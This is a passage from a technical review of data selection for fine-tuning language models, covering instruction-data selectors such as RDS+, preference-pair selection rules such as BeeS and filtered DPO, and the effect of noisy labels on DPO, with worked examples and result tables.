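| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
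| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Both perplexity selectors and IFD did worse than random throughout, and even worse when the pool was larger. A likely reason is that selecting the same number of examples from a larger pool takes a more extreme part of the ranking. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of 200,000 but less than the top 0.2% of 5.8 million. If the highest-ranked examples are strange text or a single kind of task, a larger pool supplies more of them. The perplexity selector drew heavily on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, and IFD on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

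The two random rows also differ in score. Open Orca, a set of model-written answers, makes up 71% of the pool, so it also makes up most of a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from each source as far as possible raised the score by three points at 326,000 examples, without scoring any examples. This gain is nearly half of RDS+'s lead over plain random selection.

#### How RDS+ works

RDS+ is a form of representation-based data similarity. It looks for pool examples that resemble a small set of query examples, in four steps:

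1. Run each pool example through a pretrained model and record the last layer's hidden state at every token. A hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token.
2. Average these lists into one vector, giving token i of L the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L). With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because their states can draw on all the earlier text.
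3. Do the same for the queries, and compute the cosine similarity between each query and each pool example, which is highest when their vectors point in the same direction.
4. Go through the queries in turn, each time adding the most similar example not yet in the subset, until the subset is full.

When there are several tasks, the method selects examples for each in turn, ranking every example by its similarity to that task's closest query.

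The queries come from the target benchmarks. They include the eight worked examples used in GSM8K prompts, 50 AlpacaEval instructions, and 500 training questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. These items do not count toward the scores, but they share the tests' format and subject matter. RDS+ therefore uses information about the tests to select data that resembles them, which a random draw does not do.

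The researchers also tested RDS+ with queries from outside the seven benchmarks. With WildChat queries, its score at 326,000 examples fell from 50.9 to 47.8, about the same as balanced random. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 50.4, which suggests that RDS+ can work without examples from the target tasks. But this result did not hold for the Tülu 3 pool of 4.8 million examples. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 selected examples, RDS+ scored 67.3 using Arena Hard queries, compared with 76.1 using benchmark queries and 74.7 for balanced random. The model trained on the Arena Hard selection had the best AlpacaEval result, 84.5, but it scored 66.3 on SQuAD, while both random controls scored above 87.

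A small subset chosen with RDS+ can also match a much larger pool. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way scored within 0.1 points of training on all 5.8 million, and selecting more than a million did better than the full pool. A balanced random subset of 326,000 scored a little over three points lower than the RDS+ subset, so better selection made up for the roughly three points lost by using less data.

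#### Later tests of RDS+

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that random subsets often matched or beat popular selectors, especially as the subsets grew. They retested RDS+ on five tasks with three random draws. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, but random selection was competitive with it on programming at the larger sizes, and LESS did best on the other three tasks. Nayak and colleagues also sorted the pool into tenths by similarity to the queries and trained on 500 examples from each. For RDS+, similarity hardly predicted the result, and on BBH the least similar tenth gave the lowest loss on the queries, so similarity to the target may not be the only reason RDS+ works.

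Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the subset closest to the queries can outperform a random one of the same size. One term in this limit shrinks as the subset grows, but extremely slowly for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Another term, which measures how much the pool differs from the target task, does not shrink. The proof assumes a simpler loss than a language model has, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that random selection should do well when the pool already resembles the target. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), a selector's advantage over random was small when the pool and the target examples came from the same dataset.

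*ICLHerd* (2026) still describes random selection as a surprisingly strong baseline on the 5.8-million-example pool. Its selector beat RDS+, the strongest of the older methods, across tasks and three sizes of Qwen3 (p ≈ 0.007). RDS+ fell short of the full data in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, which says that nobody yet understands well why this kind of selection works.

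### Coverage

If random selection has an advantage over a poor selector, it may be that it keeps the pool's mix of examples. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, looked for this in models trained on the hardest examples. They used five difficulty scores:

- perplexity
- the model's average confidence in the right answer during training
- how much that confidence varies between epochs
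- how much the gradients vary
- how much the question helps a model predict the answer

Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and common sense. Random selection was always competitive and often best. Most methods stopped improving at or before half the data, which the researchers take as a sign of redundancy.

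To measure coverage, they turn each example into a vector using the model's last hidden state and group the vectors into clusters. P is the share of the pool in each cluster, Q is the subset's share, and M is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

where the sums run over clusters. It is zero when the subset has the same mix as the pool and grows as the two mixes move apart, so a low JSD means good coverage.

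Take a pool with 50% of its examples in cluster A, 30% in B and 20% in C. Suppose C contains the hardest examples, and a difficulty selector returns a subset with shares of 10%, 20% and 70%. The averages in M are 30%, 25% and 45%. With natural logarithms, the first sum is

0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.45) = 0.148

The second sum, calculated the same way from Q, is 0.155. The JSD is the average of the two sums, 0.151. A random subset might have shares of 48%, 31% and 21%, which gives a JSD of about 0.0002.

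Random selection had the lowest JSD for every dataset, model and subset size. For each of the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between JSD and accuracy across methods and sizes was between −0.71 and −0.90, so subsets with better coverage tended to produce more accurate models. But subset size could account for part of this. A subset with 75% of the pool can't have a very different mix from the pool, and it also gives the model more to learn from. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

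Their next experiment held size fixed. They built a selector that groups the pool into as many clusters as the subset needs examples, then picks one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it usually did better. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6 on MMLU, against 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for all 50,000 examples. On HumanEval, though, no subset came close to the full data, because the programming examples in this mixture were far from redundant. With 25% of the data, the selector scored 40.2 and random selection 37.5, compared with 45.9 for the full set.

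This selector takes one example from each cluster, which gives small clusters as much weight as large ones, so it does not quite minimize the JSD. In the three-cluster example, equal shares would have a JSD of 0.017, much lower than the hard subset's but higher than the random subset's. The gains on Tülu 3 may therefore come from including more of the rare kinds of examples rather than from matching the pool more closely.

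*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) also reports that random subsets cover more of a pool as they grow. DEITA's subsets covered less than random ones, despite its rule against near-duplicates. But DEITA was the only selector that consistently beat random in Diddee and Ippolito's AlpacaEval tests, so a subset can score well on some benchmarks without good coverage.

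### Why other studies report wins

Many of the reported wins come from Alpaca, a small, single-source pool with many weak answers for a filter to remove. In a pool with many sources, ranking everything by one score can fill the subset with one kind of example. IFD's selections from OpenHermes, for instance, had instructions averaging only 42 tokens. When Xia and colleagues ranked examples within clusters instead, four quality-based selectors improved in six of eight tests. But the two kinds of pool differ in source and cleanliness as well as size. The comparison between pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples is better evidence about size because the smaller pool is a random sample of the larger one.

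Results for random selection vary even on Alpaca. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of 1% to 15% always did worse than the full dataset, while data chosen by the paper's own selector did better. Shen's random subset also did better than the full dataset, but Shen used a newer Llama model and different tests.

A selector can also look good or bad depending on which random draw it is compared with. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five random draws from OpenHermes, its scores ranged from 51.64 to 54.01. The selector DiverseEvol scored 53.45, which is 1.8 points above the lowest draw and 0.6 below the highest.

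The choice of benchmark can matter even more. On the 5.8-million-example pool, the IFD subset scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval and the plain random subset scored 33.9, but averaged over all seven tasks, IFD was almost nine points behind random. Han and Huang also found that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval and lost to it on BBH.

Some selected subsets do beat random ones, including those of Cui and colleagues on judged tests. *LARF* (2026), which trains models to rate how well search results match a query, kept a third of its training data. Training on a random third scored 36.85 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights every relevance category equally, and training on the full data scored 37.40. Sampling evenly across topics raised the score to 38.12, and balancing the relevance categories as well raised it to 39.29. Selection had a real effect here, but balancing the categories is also likely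 to raise a score that weights them equally.

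## How preference pairs are chosen and what the subsets achieved

A preference pair has two responses to score instead of one, and a label that marks the preferred one. Selectors for preference data can therefore measure how good the chosen response is, how far apart the two responses are, or whether another judgment agrees with the label.

### What a selector can score

The external reward margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses:

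M_ex = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The margin is large and positive when the reward model scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, and negative when it scores the rejected response higher.

The implicit reward gap needs no reward model, because a model trained with DPO defines a reward of its own. The gap is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss:

M_im = β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

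Suppose preference training made the chosen response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely. The gap is then β log 40, or about 0.37 when β is 0.1. The model that supplies π_θ must already have had some preference training, since otherwise it equals π_ref and every gap is zero. This model is often different from the one the developer wants to fine-tune.

A selection method can also judge a pair by its chosen response alone. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) drops a pair if a reward model scores the chosen response below one that the model being trained writes for the same prompt.

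Other selectors combine two signals, the external margin and the implicit gap. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents BeeS, which keeps pairs for which both are large. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment potential", |M_ex| − |M_im|, which is the size of the external margin minus the size of the implicit gap. The two are equal at the optimum of DPO's objective, so the difference estimates how much the model still has to learn from a pair.

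Three invented pairs show how much these rules differ. Pair A has a mediocre chosen response and a terrible rejected one. Pair B has a very good chosen response and a decent rejected one, and the selector's model scores them almost equally. In pair C both responses are good, but the reward model and the selector's model both score the rejected one higher, so the label may be wrong.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
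|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of chosen response | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Reward of rejected response | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| External margin | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Implicit gap | 5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Reward of the model's own response | 3 | 4 | 3 |

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest external margin first | A, B, C |
| Largest implicit gap first | A, B, C |
| BeeS | A, B, C |
| Smallest implicit gap first, counting the sign | C, B, A |
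| Smallest implicit gap first, ignoring the sign | B, C, A |
| Highest alignment potential first | B, A, C |
| Filtered DPO | keeps B and C |
| Chosen response must have the higher reward | keeps A and B |

Pair A comes first under three of these rules, last under two, and filtered DPO throws it out.

### BeeS and large margins

Deng and colleagues prove, for a simple reward function, that random label errors shrink the fitted weights toward zero. If the labels were completely random, the best fit would be no preference at all. Errors are less likely to have flipped the labels of pairs with large margins, so training on those pairs should counteract the shrinkage.

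The method has four steps:

1. Train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the pool.
2. Compute every pair's implicit gap with that model (leaving out β) and its external margin with an 8B reward model.
3. Turn each margin m into a rough probability that the label is right, p = (m − L) / (U − L), after cutting m off at L and U. L is −2, and U depends on the largest margins in the pool.
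4. Combine the two as P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)], and keep the pairs with the highest P.

If U is 8, pair A gets probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, which combine to 0.90. Pair B gets 0.5 and 0.25, which combine to 0.25. Pair C's implicit gap is below L, so one of its probabilities is zero, which is enough to make P zero.

The main experiment trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each pool. Training ran for two epochs, the same as for the full pools. One pool was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of responses from many models, scored by GPT-4. The other used responses that Llama 3 itself wrote to UltraFeedback's prompts. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives raw win rates, and its last column gives the net gain in length-controlled win rate. The four columns of differences are calculated from the paper's scores.

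| Pool and starting model | Full pool | Random 6k | BeeS 6k | Size effect | Selection effect | Net gain | Net gain, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, base | 15.30 | 10.96 | 19.09 | −4.34 | +8.13 | +3.79 | +2.21 |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 26.54 | 24.59 | 30.46 | −1.95 | +5.87 | +3.92 | +1.39 |
| Llama responses, base | 16.45 | 9.51 | 20.01 | −6.94 | +10.50 | +3.56 | +1.75 |
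| Llama responses, Instruct | 32.44 | 31.92 | 36.47 | −0.52 | +4.55 | +4.03 | +4.05 |

The raw gain is close to four points in each of the four settings. Correcting for length cuts it by roughly half or more in three of them, so longer responses probably account for part of it. Redundancy can't explain the gains, because the random subset always did worse than the full pool.

A smaller experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000-pair subsets of three pools, and the BeeS subset beat the full pool on two of them. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate was 83.25% for the BeeS subset, 46.50% for the random subset and 36.75% for the full pool. On UltraFeedback, BeeS scored 91.68%, random 82.86% and the full pool 80.99%. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the full pool had the highest win rate at 92.00%, followed by BeeS at 90.25% and random at 84.25%.

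Selecting pairs by a single margin was less reliable than combining the implicit and external margins. The pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than randomly chosen pairs on TL;DR, and those with the largest external margins did worse than random ones on HH. When Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, models trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs also sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates fell by more than ten points.

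The scores are reported without any measure of spread across seeds. The closest thing to a safety test is the set of 400 HH prompts, where GPT-4 was asked to pick the response that was "more helpful or harmless". A helpful answer to a harmful request could win under that wording.

#### Pairs that the model writes during training

In online DPO, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and a reward model or judge labels them. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of this with 20,000 prompts each and used BeeS to keep 5,000 pairs per round. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on these subsets scored about two to four points higher than the version trained on all the pairs. The experiment did not include a random subset of 5,000 pairs for comparison, so the gain could come from using fewer pairs rather than from how BeeS chose them.

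*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a different selector with random selection. The selector chose prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then pairs with the largest implicit gap in either direction. Across models of up to 7B parameters, several seeds and several judges, the selected pairs gave little or no improvement in win rate over random ones, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. BeeS also uses the sign of the gap and an external reward, so it might still do better.

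Oh and colleagues also trained on harmlessness data, scored the results with reward models and GPT-5 mini, and checked general ability on seven benchmarks. With a weak reward model as the judge, win rates could pass 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. Selection did help Gemma 2B, whose accuracy collapsed in some runs on random subsets but held steady in runs on selected ones.

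### Small implicit gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) do nearly the reverse of BeeS, ranking the pool by implicit gap and keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They argue that pairs the model can't yet separate should teach it more, because the DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−M_im), which shrinks as the gap grows.

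The weight is even larger for negative gaps. Qi and colleagues call these gaps undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference, and their argument assumes the data has none. But their ranking takes the sign into account, so it selects the pairs with the most negative gaps first and would take pair C before pair B.

They computed the gaps with an 8B Llama 3 model that had been through several rounds of DPO, then used the selected pairs to train Tülu 3 8B, starting from its SFT version. GPT-4o judged the models on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are raw win rates, and the last three columns are again calculated from the paper's scores:

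| Pool | Full pool | Random 10% | Smallest gaps 10% | Size effect | Selection effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 385,000 pairs | 16.52 | 15.49 | 16.74 | −1.03 | +1.25 | +0.22 |
| Skywork, 77,000 | 17.54 | 18.57 | 19.38 | +1.03 | +0.81 | +1.84 |
| UltraFeedback, 61,000 | 16.82 | 17.49 | 19.52 | +0.67 | +2.03 | +2.70 |
| RLHFlow, 100,000 | 17.93 | 18.13 | 19.44 | +0.20 | +1.31 | +1.51 |

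The subset also beat the full pool on length-controlled win rate in three cases and practically tied on UltraFeedback, at 18.41 against 18.44. But a random tenth beat the full pool on raw win rate in three of the four cases, so some of the net gain does not come from the ranking. The selection effect is one or two points, based on single scores without repeated seeds.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the same subsets. Their overall accuracy was above random on all four pools but below the full pool on three. On the safety part of the test, which checks whether a reward model scores the safer response higher, reward models trained on the selected subsets beat those trained on the full pool every time. The study did not test whether the DPO-trained models comply with harmful requests.

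### How opposite rules can both report gains

Distinguishing the two kinds of margin resolves part of the conflict. Deng and colleagues found that external margins and implicit gaps barely correlate, so a rule that keeps pairs with large external margins and one that keeps pairs with small implicit gaps can both favour a pair such as B, whose responses clearly differ in a way the model hasn't learned yet. Alignment potential is designed to find these pairs. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 40% subsets, selecting pairs by alignment potential beat both single-margin rules and a uniform random 40%.

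The formula subtracts absolute values because signed values can make a mislabelled pair look extremely valuable. In one such pair from the data, the reward model scored the wrong answer higher by 6.2, while the language model scored the right one higher by 5.5. Subtracting the signed values gives 11.7, almost seven times the pool's average for that measure. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below that measure's average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often for pairs chosen with absolute values.

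This doesn't reconcile BeeS with the method of Qi and colleagues, which sorts pairs by the same implicit gap but in the opposite direction. Both used UltraFeedback. In the 3B experiment by Deng and colleagues, the pairs with the most negative gaps gave a win rate of 37.02%, against 82.86% for random pairs. Yet Qi and colleagues beat random selection with a subset filled starting from the most negative gaps.

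The models that computed the gaps may explain the difference. BeeS used a small model trained on the pool itself, so a strongly negative gap suggests a pair that contradicts the pool's usual pattern. A heavily trained model from elsewhere may produce negative gaps for other reasons. The harmful subset was also more extreme, at about 3% of the pool instead of 10%, and the two studies used different fine-tuned models and AlpacaEval versions. Neither study tried the other's selector model, so these explanations remain guesses.

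If a random tenth can beat the full pool, two opposite rankings can also beat it without either having found the best pairs. Not every selection rule works well, however. Selective DPO, which drops pairs that are too hard for the model, beat the random subset's raw win rate on only one of the four pools in the comparison by Qi and colleagues.

### Filtered DPO

Filtered DPO selects pairs without using the distance between their responses. Morimura and colleagues argue that a poor chosen response does more damage than a good rejected one. A prompt has many good answers, so making one of them less likely does little harm, whereas making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from all the good ones. The filter runs again before each epoch, so the standard for keeping a pair rises as the model improves.

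A 1.4B model trained with the filter on an equal mix of higher-quality and lower-quality pairs did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on higher-quality pairs alone. A second test used a 2.8B model and versions of the HH data in which a quarter of the responses were the originals and the model's SFT version wrote the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with those of the SFT version. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness.

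These averages come from three seeds, and the experiments with mixed quality used five runs, so the results are steadier than most on preference data. But the baseline was ordinary DPO on all the pairs, and there was no comparison with a random subset of the same size. The harmlessness result does measure safety, but its pool contained only harmlessness data, so safety examples were not a rare category that a filter could lose.

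### UltraMix

The selectors so far mostly look at one pool and one or two scores. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built a new mixture from five open preference datasets: Tülu's 272,898 pairs, UltraFeedback, a 44,218-pair collection called ORPO, 10,681 prompts from HelpSteer2, and about 55,000 pairs of correct and buggy code. Llama 3.3 70B labelled every prompt's quality, difficulty and task, and a reward model scored both responses. They then filtered the data in stages:

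1. Keep pairs whose prompt is good or excellent and not very easy, and whose chosen response has the higher reward.
2. Drop pairs whose chosen response is in the bottom quarter of its dataset by reward. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add back 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, then 3,000 high-reward pairs on information seeking and reasoning, even if their prompts are only average.

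The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu, and 81% of them come from Tülu. Each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had a higher average score when trained on UltraMix than on any of the five source datasets. The lead over Tülu, usually the best of the five, was between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The average covers 14 benchmarks with fixed answers or runnable code, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

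The versions that leave out part of the recipe are more informative than the headline result:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu, all pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture, reward-order filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, all steps except reward order | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix after step 3 (170,000) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
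| UltraMix, final (190,000) | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| Tülu, reward-order filter only | 54.94 | 60.48 |

Neither filter alone beats Tülu when applied to the mixture, and Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the steps work only in combination. But the last row shows that removing the pairs in which the rejected response had the higher reward improved Tülu by almost a point for both models. The same filter also improved the average for each of the other four datasets.

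A likely explanation is that the variants test the mixing as well as the filtering. Without the other steps, weaker datasets probably make up more of the mixture. Llama, for example, scored only 50.16 when trained on the code pairs alone.

For Llama, nearly all of UltraMix's lead over Tülu appeared in step 4, when the researchers put pairs back. After three rounds of removal, UltraMix led by only 0.20 points, and the 20,000 restored pairs added 1.88. The first filters had cut instruction-following tasks too deeply, so the gain seems to come more from restoring coverage than from stricter quality control.

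Djuhera and colleagues also tried a large-margin rule on HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset. Keeping only pairs with reward gaps above the 60th percentile lowered the average score by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose chosen response had the higher reward raised it by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. The large-margin rule kept far fewer pairs, and there was no random subset of the same size for comparison, so the loss may come from the smaller dataset rather than the large margins.

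UltraMix was not compared with a randomly chosen subset either. The reported scores don't include repeat runs with different seeds, and none of the 14 benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests. The researchers labeled every pair for safety but left the labels out of the recipe because earlier work had found no significant correlation between them and performance after training.

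## Removing wrong labels

Deleting wrong labels makes the remaining data more accurate but leaves less of it. Whether the small subset then beats the full dataset depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes cancel out.

### Errors, biases and disagreements

Random errors, such as a labeller clicking on the wrong response, have no common direction, so they largely cancel out over many examples. In the simplest model, every label has the same chance of being flipped. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) expect errors in practice to be more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

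A systematic error pushes many labels the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of labellers who assume longer answers are more helpful and labellers who prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with the labeller's state during the work. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove errors like these, because the model learns the bias more precisely.

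A label can go against the majority without being wrong. If 30% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one, about 30% of single labels will favor the detailed answer. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, ordinary DPO already skews a model toward the majority. A selector that deletes minority labels as mistakes would skew it further.

People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these contradictions may be slips, while others may mean the person had no stable preference to report.

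A single label often isn't enough to tell whether it is sound or reversed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that when the two are equally likely, even the best test based on people's true preferences is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp|d|), where d is the true difference in reward between the responses. If 73% of people prefer one response, the test is wrong 27% of the time. If 98% do, it is wrong 2% of the time. Flipped labels are therefore easy to identify only where nearly everyone would agree on the better response.

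One way around the limit is to judge labellers rather than individual labels. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing chatbot users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from many choices and keeps only the labels of attentive users.

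### How many labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable labelling errors, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The high figures for HH and SHP probably overstate the errors in those two datasets. Both record which of two responses people preferred, but the tool seems to have judged responses one at a time, so its figures are not shares of reversed pairs. A classifier that sees only one response in a pair will often guess wrong, even if every label is right.

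Other estimates for preference data are still substantial. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites earlier reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH is inconsistent. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that 20% to 40% of commonly used preference pairs are noisy, and cites a range of 19% to 37% for crowd workers. Both ranges count disagreement with a reference such as an expert, so they include differences of taste.

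In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and reward models. The share they discarded, 35%, depends on how strict the checks were as well as on how many labels were wrong.

The CoachLM experts found 46.8% of Alpaca's instruction pairs deficient. That figure includes pairs with faults of tone, so it is only an upper limit on the share with wrong answers.

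### What random errors can explain

A simplified model shows how much damage random flips can do. Suppose a pool has many pairs that bear on the same preference, such as whether an answer should include a worked example. Score a label +1 if it favours the answer with the example and −1 if it favours the other, and let μ be the average score when every label is right. If a random share e of the labels is flipped, the average becomes

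(1 − e)μ + e(−μ) = (1 − 2e)μ

With 25% of the labels flipped, half of the signal is gone. The random variation in the average hardly changes, though. If each pair carries only a weak signal (μ is small), the average of n labels varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample, whether or not some are flipped. The ratio of signal to variation is then (1 − 2e)μ√n for n noisy pairs and μ√m for m clean ones. The two are equal when

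m = n(1 − 2e)²

A pool of n noisy pairs is about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² clean pairs. A perfectly clean subset of kn pairs therefore beats the full pool only if k is greater than (1 − 2e)².

| Share flipped | Clean pairs that 60,000 are worth | Share a clean subset must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48,600 | 81% |
| 10% | 38,400 | 64% |
| 20% | 21,600 | 36% |
| 25% | 15,000 | 25% |
| 30% | 9,600 | 16% |
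| 40% | 2,400 | 4% |

If 25% of the labels are flipped, the full 60,000 pairs are worth 15,000 clean ones, so they should beat a perfectly clean subset of 6,000. That subset would still easily beat a random 6,000, which is worth only 1,500 clean pairs. A selector can therefore be very good at removing errors and still not beat the full pool. A clean tenth of the pool wins only if more than about 34% of the labels are flipped.

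*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor in a different way. It proves an upper limit on the error of a noise-corrected version of DPO. The limit is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d here is the number of parameters, so keeping it constant at flip rate e takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. The proof assumes a known flip rate and a simpler kind of model than a full language model.

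The calculation also shows that removing random errors should favour large subsets. If a quarter of 60,000 labels are wrong, deleting exactly those leaves 45,000 clean pairs, whereas the full pool was only as useful as 15,000 clean pairs. Cutting further, to 6,000, only discards good data. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern after flipping labels in the training data for reward models. Their method drops samples whose labels conflict with those of similar responses, and it worked best when it dropped about the same share of samples as had been flipped.

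Random errors are therefore a poor explanation for why 10% subsets of UltraFeedback beat the full pool in the studies by Deng and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. A clean 10% subset would beat the full pool only if UltraFeedback's error rate were more than five times the share that Cleanlab flagged. HH seems to have worse labels, yet it was the only one of the three pools where the BeeS subset did worse than the full pool. The subset may have been too small, because 2,000 pairs would be little more than 1% of all of HH.

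#### Where the model fails

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose a pool has n examples, and a bias in its labels adds a fixed amount b to what the model learns. The squared error is then about b² + c/n for the full pool and c/(kn) for a clean subset containing a fraction k of it, where c is a constant. Adding data shrinks c/n but not b², so in a large enough pool even a very small clean fraction gives lower error. A selector produces this gain only if it doesn't share the bias. For example, a judge model biased towards long answers won't remove labels that favour them.

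The formula also assumes a weak signal, and it understates the damage from wrong labels when the signal is stronger. If 90% of clean labels agree on a preference, flipping a quarter of them adds variation that wasn't there before. By a more exact calculation, 60,000 such pairs are worth about 6,400 clean ones instead of 15,000. At 95% agreement they are worth about 3,600, so the 6,000 clean pairs would be the better training set. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this, with a steeper decline on a version of HH than on UltraFeedback, whose chosen and rejected responses are closer together.

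Real filters also leave errors behind. If a filter keeps 40% of the pool and cuts the error rate from 25% to 10%, the subset is equivalent to a set of clean pairs 0.4 × 0.64 = 25.6% the size of the pool. The full pool is equivalent to 25%, so even this fairly good filter yields only a slight improvement.

### Experiments with injected errors

Researchers can test these predictions by corrupting a known share of the labels. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train T5-Large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. They treated an 11B reward model's preferences as correct, using it both to label the pairs and to judge the results.

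When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong. This pattern roughly fits the calculation if the pool was larger than necessary. At 30% errors, a pool loses about five-sixths of its effective size, but the remainder may still be enough. Going from 40% to 45% removes three-quarters of the effective size that is left.

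They also tried a filter that keeps pairs with a large reward difference between the two responses. They tested it on random flips and on two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs. At a threshold that removed over half of the data, the filter consistently raised win rates for both kinds of close-pair error, but it did nothing for random flips. (A much stricter threshold lowered performance throughout.)

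The random flips work as a control. The filter removed close pairs in every case, but with random flips the error rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same, and the win rate didn't improve. This is good evidence that the smaller sets won because they had fewer errors. But the filter used the same reward model that determined which labels were correct, which no real selector can do.

#### Losses that tolerate errors

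Instead of deleting pairs, a developer can change the loss. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L′ the loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Two well-known variants use an assumed error rate e for every pair:

cDPO: (1 − e)L + eL′

rDPO: [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Conservative DPO (cDPO) makes the model less confident in every label. Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, adjusts the loss so that its average over random label flips exactly equals the loss on clean labels. When the flip rate e is 25%, the adjusted loss is 1.5L − 0.5L′, where L is the loss on the label as given and L′ is the loss on the reversed label. However, rDPO can't restore the information that the flips destroyed.

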